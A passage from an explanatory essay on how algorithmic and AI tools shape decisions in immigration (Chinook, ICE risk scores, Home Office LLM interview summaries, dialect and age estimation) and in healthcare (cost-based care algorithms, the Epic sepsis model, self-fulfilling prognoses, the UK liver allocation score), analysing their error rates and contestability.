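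Critics often confuse the triage model with Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that IRCC introduced in 2018. Chinook copies details from the main case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can read many applications in rows instead of opening each one. It can highlight risk indicators or keywords that the department has entered, and offers standard wording for refusal notes. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI or decision-making algorithm, and that officers must still consider each application.

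Even if that description is accurate, it does not settle the complaint that Chinook makes it easy to refuse people in bulk. Two applicants may receive the same paragraph because their cases were alike or because the officer chose the nearest template. The working spreadsheet could have helped show which, but officers did not keep it after entering their decisions in the main system. Understanding a spreadsheet takes no special expertise, so the difficulty is the missing record. Canadian courts have since had to decide whether such notes are adequate under the legal duty to give reasons.

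### A US risk score that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment since about 2013 to help decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases continue. An officer enters information such as criminal history, past immigration violations and family ties. The software rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommends what to do, though a supervisor can overrule the recommendation.

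In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, found that the tool was time-consuming and ineffective in determining whom to release. Reuters reported in June 2018 that ICE had removed "release" from the tool's recommendations in 2017. An ICE spokesman told Reuters that staff could still override the result.

A mother with a settled address and no criminal record could thus have had the same low ratings in 2016 and 2018, but the software could recommend her release only in 2016. This difference did not come from any change in the evidence about risk. Kate Evans and Robert Koulish, in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), use government records to trace earlier changes to the scoring as well, and argue that ICE repeatedly adjusted the tool in favour of detention. A study of how well the ratings predicted absconding would not have detected the 2017 change,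 because that change affected only how ICE used the ratings.

The New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued ICE in 2020, calculated that ICE's New York office released about 47% of people it considered low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and 3% from then until September 2019. The software was not solely responsible for this fall, because the Trump administration had also told ICE to detain more people, and supervisors could have overruled the software's recommendations and released people. The policy probably changed both the software and the supervisors' decisions.

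The assessment's arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but ICE did not show detained people how it reached the recommendation. The public learned about the missing option only when journalists and lawyers asked.

### Newer American systems for finding and monitoring people

In July 2025 ICE told its officers to treat people who had entered the country without inspection as ineligible for release on bond. Many federal judges rejected that reading of the law. Where the instruction applies, a low risk score does not affect whether someone can ask for bond. Software has more influence over whom ICE arrests.

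ICE agreed in April 2025 to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for removal and track departures. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, based on a user guide it had obtained. ELITE shows potential targets on a map, provides a file on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Some of its data comes from the federal health department.

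The score concerns where somebody lives, and a high score is not evidence that the person may lawfully be deported. To interpret it, an officer would need to know how often addresses with a given score are correct. If only 70% of addresses with a score of 90 were correct, agents who read the score as a 90% chance would go to the wrong home three times in ten, when they expected to do so once in ten. ICE could check this using the results of its own visits, without revealing any targets or Palantir's code.

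ICE also uses a learned model, the Hurricane Score, for people it monitors outside detention. According to the homeland security department's public inventory of its AI systems, the model predicts whether someone will abscond, on a scale from one to five, and officers can consider the score when they choose how closely to monitor that person. The feedback loop from the streaming tool could easily recur here. People who must check in every day have more chances to miss an appointment than people who check in once a month. If ICE counts missed appointments as signs of absconding, close monitoring will produce the evidence used to justify it. Publishing the model's inputs would help outsiders look for this problem, but because the model is learned, they would also need its scores for similar people under different levels of monitoring.

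## Machine-made evidence in asylum cases

IPIC and the Hurricane Score influence which person an official deals with next, or how strictly the official treats them. Other immigration software produces material that officials read as evidence, such as a summary of an interview or an estimate of a person's age. An official who reads that a man gave the wrong date for his arrest will probably find his claim less credible, even if the software made the mistake. A government can still truthfully say that the software decides nothing, because it makes no recommendations.

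Asylum cases are especially vulnerable to this because they often depend on whether the official believes the applicant. A refugee must have a well-founded fear of persecution, and people who flee rarely bring proof. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, describes the procedure in Britain. The Home Office screens applicants, interviews them at length about why they fled, and gives a written decision, which they can usually appeal to a tribunal. The official who decides may not have conducted the interview, and so may know the applicant only from the file.

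### From interview transcript to summary

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Caseworkers across the asylum system have had it since April 2026. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

In an invented case, Amir Hosseini tells his interviewer that police in Iran arrested him after a protest in the last month of the Iranian year 1401. That month ended on 20 March 2023, but the interpreter converts the year to 2022, and the wrong date goes into the transcript on page 14. On page 38, Hosseini corrects the mistake. He also says that two men later came to his mother's house, and that she did not know who they were.

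According to the software's summary, police arrested Hosseini in 2022 and have since visited his family home. The caseworker compares this with a court summons from April 2023, which mentions an arrest the month before, and with a letter from Hosseini's mother about two strangers. The caseworker concludes that Hosseini was wrong about his arrest and exaggerated the authorities' interest in him. Neither problem exists in the full transcript, which includes a correction and a qualification that the summary left out.

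The wrong year is also hard to catch, because a reviewer who looked up the arrest on page 14 would find 2022 there. In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple.

Hosseini could still appeal successfully. He or his lawyer can get the transcript and the audio recording, and page 38 clears up the point about the date. A decision can be unlawful if it rests on a material error of fact that causes unfairness. A summary that left out something in his favour, such as a witness he named, would be much harder to spot, because a refusal letter need not mention a fact the caseworker overlooked.

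To contest the summary itself, Hosseini would need to see it before the decision, with page references, and have a chance to correct it. Alsherif and Deen (2026) write in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries, and that the Home Office refuses to disclose the prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model). The prompt would help an expert work out why the tool drops corrections, but Hosseini needs only the summary and the transcript to show that it dropped his.

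### From question to country-policy answer

The second tool, Asylum Policy Search, is a chat interface that caseworkers have used since July 2025. A caseworker types a question about conditions in a country, and the software finds and summarises passages from the Home Office's country policy notes.

Suppose a note says that people who attended a single protest are not generally at risk unless the police have already arrested them. If a caseworker asks whether people who attended one protest are at risk and the answer leaves out the exception, Hosseini's claim will look weak even if the caseworker believes all of it.

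This kind of error is easier to trace because the tool gives references, and the Home Office says caseworkers need to open the full note. The notes are also public, so a lawyer can check whether a refusal letter misstates one. But the error may partly come from the caseworker's question, since the software might have found the exception if asked about people with a previous arrest. An applicant would therefore need the question, the answer and the version of the note that the software searched.

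### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on tests of both tools, each in two decision-making units that were available to take part:

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
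| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23-minute saving was 32%, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The savings are plausible but imprecise, because caseworkers reported their own times and the evaluation does not say that the Home Office assigned them to the groups at random.

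Specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Among users, 23% said they were not fully confident in the summaries. This was probably six people, because the survey of users' opinions had 26 responses.

The Home Office also checked the quality of a sample of decisions and found similar results with and without each tool. In the pilot, however, specialists removed bad summaries before caseworkers saw them, whereas caseworkers now receive summaries that nobody has screened. The summary tool could therefore do harm now even if it did none in the pilot and the model and caseworkers are the same. The evaluation also does not give the size of the sample used to check quality, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the check could have missed.

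None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. They may be right, but Hosseini's caseworker would have said the same, because he would have believed he was relying on Hosseini's own account.

### What 203 checks can show

In October 2026, Open Rights Group published the results of a six-month investigation based on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. It found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the department planned no independent audit.

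The percentage is based on an estimate. Experts checked 203 summaries, and the group assumed that the Home Office had processed about 70,000 cases, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

That gap matters less than it seems to, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many items somebody checks, unless the sample is a large part of the total. If a share p of all summaries is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So if experts check n summaries and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n:

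| Checks with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 203 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An error-free sample of 203 summaries would have supported the same 1.5% limit whether the tool had produced 10,000 summaries or 70,000. Checking 0.3% of a million summaries is enough because that means checking 3,000, but 0.3% of a thousand is only three, which is far too few.

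Of the 203 summaries in the sample, 45 (22%) failed the first review. Experts gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 of those failed (15% of the whole sample). If the 203 were a random sample, the share that would fail both reviews is probably between 10% and 20%. This is enough to show that the problem is common, but the Home Office needs more checks to find out whether the tool does worse for particular nationalities or languages. For example, 20 clean summaries from Iranian applicants would still be compatible with an error rate of about 14%.

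Open Rights Group notes that 22% and 15% are both higher than the pilot's 9%, but the figures are hard to compare because the standards differ. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's description of its current marking form. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores two or less for factual consistency. Experts also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score there does not make it fail. In the pilot, specialists did remove summaries for missing information. Hosseini's summary might have failed then and passed now, so the current figures could understate omissions, the problem that matters most to applicants.

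In four months, caseworkers sent seven reports to a separate inbox for faults. This count is weak evidence of the error rate, because caseworkers can report only the errors they notice.

The policy-search tool gets even less scrutiny. In April 2026 Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that experts were still testing it, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had ended.

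### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. It also said it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Norris had told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide.

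If caseworkers check the summary against the transcript, Hosseini's caseworker will reach page 38, but Alsherif and Deen note that they do not have to check. Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent on transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. That goes slightly too far, since people can read a long document faster when they already know the outline. Still, someone who reads faster because they expect a certain story is more likely to miss a one-line correction to it.

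Caseworkers also have reasons to hurry. John Tuckett, the independent inspector of borders and immigration, examined asylum casework before the summaries came into general use. He found that managers focused on productivity, with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality, and that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years (Tuckett, 2026, *An inspection of asylum casework*).

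The Home Office could settle much of this by planting known errors in summaries of old cases and counting how many caseworkers notice them. For now, outsiders have little information. The ICO ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold information about the pilot's evaluation, and neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. Tuckett's office has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, but will not confirm that it is considering these tools.

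National figures do not yet show the promised efficiency. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the group found monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing and priorities may explain this, so the figures are not evidence that the tools slow caseworkers down.

### Dialect recognition in Germany

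Germany's migration office, BAMF, has used software since 2017 to help check where applicants without reliable papers come from. An applicant describes a picture over the telephone for up to two minutes. The software compares the speech with recordings of known dialects and gives the official a list of percentages, for example 70% Levantine Arabic and 20% Iraqi Arabic. BAMF treats the result as one indication among others, and an interviewer can ask the applicant about a mismatch with their stated origin.

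Officials use the software's analysis of how an applicant speaks as evidence of which country they come from, but dialect is a poor proxy for nationality because dialect boundaries differ from national borders. People speak Levantine Arabic in Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories as well as Syria, so a match does not prove that an applicant is Syrian. In Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, the local speech is closer to Iraqi Arabic. The software could classify the dialect of a man from there correctly and still lead an official to think he had lied about being Syrian.

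In BAMF's early figures, the error rate for the main Arabic dialects was roughly 15% to 20%. Suppose 1,000 applicants say they grew up speaking Levantine Arabic, and 900 of them are telling the truth. If the software classifies 85% of each group correctly, it will report a mismatch for 135 of the truthful applicants and 85 of the others. About 61% of the 220 applicants with a mismatch would be telling the truth.

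An average error rate also hides differences between speakers. A Syrian Kurd who learned Arabic at school, or a woman who spent ten years in Cairo, may sound unlike the recordings the developers used. The software is likely to make more mistakes about them, and about speakers of any dialect for which the developers had few recordings. BAMF could measure this by testing the software on recordings of people whose origins it has confirmed in other ways, and could publish the results by region and first language.

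To contest a result, an applicant would need the recording, the full list of percentages and the error rate for people with a similar background. The recording is the most useful because an independent linguist can listen to it and give a second opinion without knowing how the software works.

### Facial age estimation

Some asylum seekers say they are under 18 but have no documents to prove it. If an official wrongly treats a child as an adult, the child may have to share a room with adult strangers. The opposite mistake can put an adult among children. According to Kapadia's *Immigration AI in 2025*, the British government announced trials in 2025 of software that estimates age from a photograph, and planned to bring the software into its procedures in 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, published in October 2026, lists age estimation among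 the uses of AI that the Home Office is trialling or has adopted.

Developers train a deep network on photographs of people whose ages they know, and it learns which facial patterns go with which age. It measures how old somebody looks. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six such algorithms on millions of official photographs. On visa photographs, the best algorithm's estimates were off by 3.1 years on average (its mean absolute error). The best algorithm in NIST's 2014 test had an error of 4.3 years.

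An average error of 3.1 years does not mean that every estimate falls within 3.1 years of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, more than four in ten will be larger than that. The same assumption gives the share of people whom an authority would class as adults at different thresholds:

| True age | Adult if estimate is 18 or over | Adult if estimate is 21 or over | Adult if estimate is 25 or over |
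|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 15% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 25 | 96% | 85% | 50% |

With a threshold of 18, the software would class 40% of 17-year-olds as adults. Raising the threshold to 25 would reduce that to 2%, but would leave 90% of 20-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds to be assessed by other means. The technology is therefore more useful for identifying people who are clearly adults than for deciding whether somebody is 17 or 19, which is the question in most hard cases.

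The table also assumes the errors are the same for everybody. NIST found they were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's, and varied by place of birth. Human Rights Watch objects that the software cannot account for children who have aged prematurely because of trauma, violence or malnutrition. If a group of children look two years older than the children in the training photographs, the share of its 17-year-olds estimated to be 21 or over doubles, from 15% to 30%. Taking five photographs instead of one would not help much, because the face would look too old in all of them.

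One argument for the software is that officials already judge age by appearance at the border, and their guesses may well be worse. A fair comparison would test both on the same young people, with ages later confirmed by documents. It would need to include people who have just made a long journey, since visa photographs of rested travellers in good light would not be enough.

A 17-year-old who wanted to contest an estimate would need to see the photograph, the estimated age and the threshold. She would also need to know how often the software had classed children of her sex and region as adults at that threshold, which she could not work out from the mean absolute error for the whole population. With this information, she could show only that the software is often wrong about people like her. To show that it was wrong about her, she would need other evidence, such as a school record or a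 full assessment by social workers, and enough time to get it before the authority moved her in with adults.

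## Predicting risk in hospitals and allocating care

Immigration authorities rarely learn whether the people they refuse would have gone home, or how old a young person without papers is. Hospitals usually find out what happened to their patients, so they can compare a model's predictions with real outcomes. But a model can predict these outcomes accurately and still lead a hospital to help the wrong people.

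### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used program.

Researchers matched the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large teaching hospital to the patients' medical records and costs. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed more uncontrolled illness among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

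The software predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year, without using race. Patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, whatever their race. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose it spends $2,000 for each chronic condition a White patient has and $1,600 for each condition a Black patient has. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $8,000, so a model that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score.

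To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until no swap would bring in a sicker patient. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how far the original selection was from one based on illness. No real model would choose as well as the simulation, because it would have to predict illness.

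The researchers therefore also trained new models on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-scoring 3% when the models predicted total cost, and 27% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the software's developer on national data, and found that predicting a combination of cost and health reduced the excess illness of Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%.

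There are sensible reasons to predict cost: sick people do cost more, insurers have cost data on everybody, and a programme meant to save money has a reason to look for expensive patients. A model trained on diagnoses instead will still underestimate the needs of people who seldom see a doctor, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. The underestimate is apparently much smaller than with a model trained on cost.

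Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem using the model's scores and a measure of health other than the one it predicted, without having to work out how the model produced those scores.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three people who die in an American hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The model is a logistic regression, like the one in Marku's case, and it recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic recommended that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

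Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published a large independent test. External validation means testing a model on people and places other than those it was built on. They used 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and a threshold of 6:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
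|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

The study also reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician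 intervened, so the model was learning to predict what doctors had already noticed.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

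The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but it flagged 38 hospital stays for each of these patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

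Too many alerts can make a system unusable. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The high number may have been due to drift, since the mix of patients had suddenly changed, but even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff on a ward full of very sick people. At another large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

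### Predictions made before treatment began

Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected one. Statisticians call this label leakage, since the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model's accuracy depended on its later scores. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time discarding more of the later scores. The last calculation used only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe suspected sepsis is.

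| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff began to test for or treat sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, and a patient with an early alert was therefore no more likely than anyone else to develop it. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so a warning would have been most useful before that point.

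Leakage accounts for at most part of the fall. Hospitals also have fewer test results early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. The researchers' simple comparison model used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that Epic's model also relied on the orders.

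A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published on its benefits for patients. One such study compared a hospital before and after it introduced the alerts, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. If the alerts caused that fall, it would matter far more than any AUROC. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no patient does better.

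### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted model, the type that car insurers use, and each health system can train it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Three independent evaluations of the second version appeared in 2026: *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues), *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues), and the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues).

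| | Four US health systems | Mass General Brigham | Tufts Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and emergency visits | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Trained on local patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff saw the alerts | Yes | No | No |
| AUROC per patient | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | 60% | 82% | 62% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% to 26% | 11% | 14.5% |

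The new version performed better than the original at every site in the four health systems. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians acted. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first relevant order.

Dutta and colleagues repeated the test at Mass General Brigham and concluded that accuracy did not fall significantly. However, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, which does not fit that conclusion well. This cutoff is probably the most demanding version of the test, because lactate had been the first sign of treatment in 47% of cases at Michigan.

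A model's score also depends on which patients are in the sample. At Mass General Brigham, the emergency department sent the patient home in 68% of the visits, and a model can score well by ranking these patients below patients who were admitted. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the group ward nurses need warnings about, the AUROC was 0.75.

The alerts may have influenced the results in the four health systems. That study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both orders can help a patient meet the definition and then be counted as correct. The researchers checked for this and found, reassuringly, that recorded sepsis had not become more common. The other two evaluations avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

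The model scores each patient repeatedly, so accuracy per patient doesn't reflect what a nurse experiences. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score. The AUROC was 0.62 on this hourly measure, compared with 0.86 per patient, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. In the same data, muting for eight hours reduced the AUROC to 0.53, apparently because early false alerts silenced later, correct ones. Training on local patients would probably improve these figures, but a hospital would need to run the same check to know by how much.

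A hospital would also need to choose its own alert threshold. Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases.

None of the three evaluations measured whether patients did better. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites better evidence for TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University. In one study, its use was associated with fewer deaths and earlier antibiotics. But the study compared patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts took longer to confirm. Clinicians may have responded fastest to the patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat.

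### Why asthma looked protective

The sepsis model's accuracy depended partly on what doctors had already done. Doctors' actions also explain why a prediction about pneumonia was correct, even though it was dangerous to use.

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model, a set of rules learned from the data, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

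Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they receive intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. The model correctly gives asthma patients a risk of 5%, because every asthma patient in its data had intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of this low estimate would raise their risk to 20%. The hospital needs to know how many would die under the new treatment, but the model only estimates deaths under the old one.

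The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use it on patients. They could read the asthma rule in the rule-based model, but they could not see what similar patterns the network had learned. Caruana's team later found the same asthma effect with a model that lets a doctor see and remove the contribution of each input. This helps only if the doctor recognises that a pattern is wrong.

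### A prognosis that confirms itself

If a hospital had acted on the asthma rule, it could have noticed the mistake, because patients whom the model rated as safe would have died at home and the model's accuracy would have fallen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse case, in which a model harms patients and its accuracy rises.

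Their example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest. It trains a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients the treatment helped most.

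In an invented example, 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 70 of the second survive for six months. Without it, 20 and 65 do. The hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy, so the model correctly predicts survival rates of 40% and 70%.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, fast-growing | Survivors, slow-growing | All survivors | AUROC |
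|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 40 | 70 | 110 | 0.65 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 20 | 70 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Only patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 65 | 105 | 0.63 |

Following the model leads to 20 additional deaths. Its AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the patients with the poor prognosis now do even worse. If the hospital had treated only the patients with fast-growing tumours, it would have spared just as many people the side effects with only five additional deaths, but the model would have looked slightly less accurate than before.

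Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not a quirk of one example. They write π₀ for the old treatment policy and π_f for the policy based on the model, and call the model self-fulfilling if

AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀)

where AUC is the AUROC under each policy. They call it harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under π_f. In their simplest setting, the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated everybody or nobody. If a hospital used to treat everybody, the treatment helps both groups, and the hospital now withholds it from patients with a poor prognosis, the model is always both self-fulfilling and harmful.

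The AUROC can also rise when patient outcomes improve. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and began to treat the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and the AUROC would both rise. So a hospital that monitors only the AUROC cannot tell whether a model is helping or harming patients.

It could also check calibration by comparing the predicted risk with the share of patients who have the outcome. In the example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but after the change only 20% do. This gap is a useful warning, but the usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would predict 20% and match the results, so nobody would have a reason to suspect that radiotherapy would have doubled these patients' chances of survival.

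The paper also shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, it was useless for that purpose. Patients with a given score must have fared the same before and after, so the model cannot have changed their outcomes.

The proofs cover a simplified setting, and the paper does not show how often this problem occurs in real hospitals. But doctors do use prognosis in this way. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is expected to be futile. To learn whether such a policy is right, a hospital has to estimate how each group would fare with and without the treatment, ideally from a randomised trial, because data on how well the score predicts survival do not show the treatment's effect.

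### The UK liver score

The British system for allocating donor livers estimates patients' outcomes with and without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, introduced it on 20 March 2018 for livers from donors who died through loss of brain function. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

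For each donated liver, a published formula gives every suitable adult on the waiting list a Transplant Benefit Score. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how much of the next five years the patient would live with this liver, and how much without a transplant. The score is the difference, and the patient with the highest score normally gets the first offer.

The five-year limit has a large effect on young patients. Consider two people whose blood tests show equally severe liver disease, again with invented numbers:

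| Expected years of life | Aged 30 | Aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years, without a transplant | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Next 5 years, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Gain over 5 years | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Next 30 years, without a transplant | 6 | 3 |
| Next 30 years, with a transplant | 24 | 13 |
| Gain over 30 years | 18 | 10 |

The older patient is more likely to die soon without a transplant, and most recipients of any age survive for five years with one. The older patient therefore has more to gain within the five years that the formula covers, while almost all of the younger patient's gain comes later.

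Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, note that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients, although it aimed to maximise the years of life gained. They also note that it reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list and made death rates similar across age groups. This suggests that older patients had been more likely to die waiting, so a defender of the scheme could fairly call the change a correction.

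The transplant service's evaluation of the scheme, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. It concludes that the scheme met its objectives, and says that the service investigates signs that the scheme may disadvantage some patients. But the complaint about age is that the objectives leave out what happens after five years, and a fall in deaths on the waiting list does not address that.

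Predicting survival over a longer period, such as 30 years, would be difficult because statisticians would have to rely on patients who had transplants decades ago, under older methods, or extrapolate from shorter records. A longer horizon would also push many people in their sixties down the list. The five-year limit contains an implicit ethical choice about how to weigh a young patient's later decades against an older patient's greater immediate danger.

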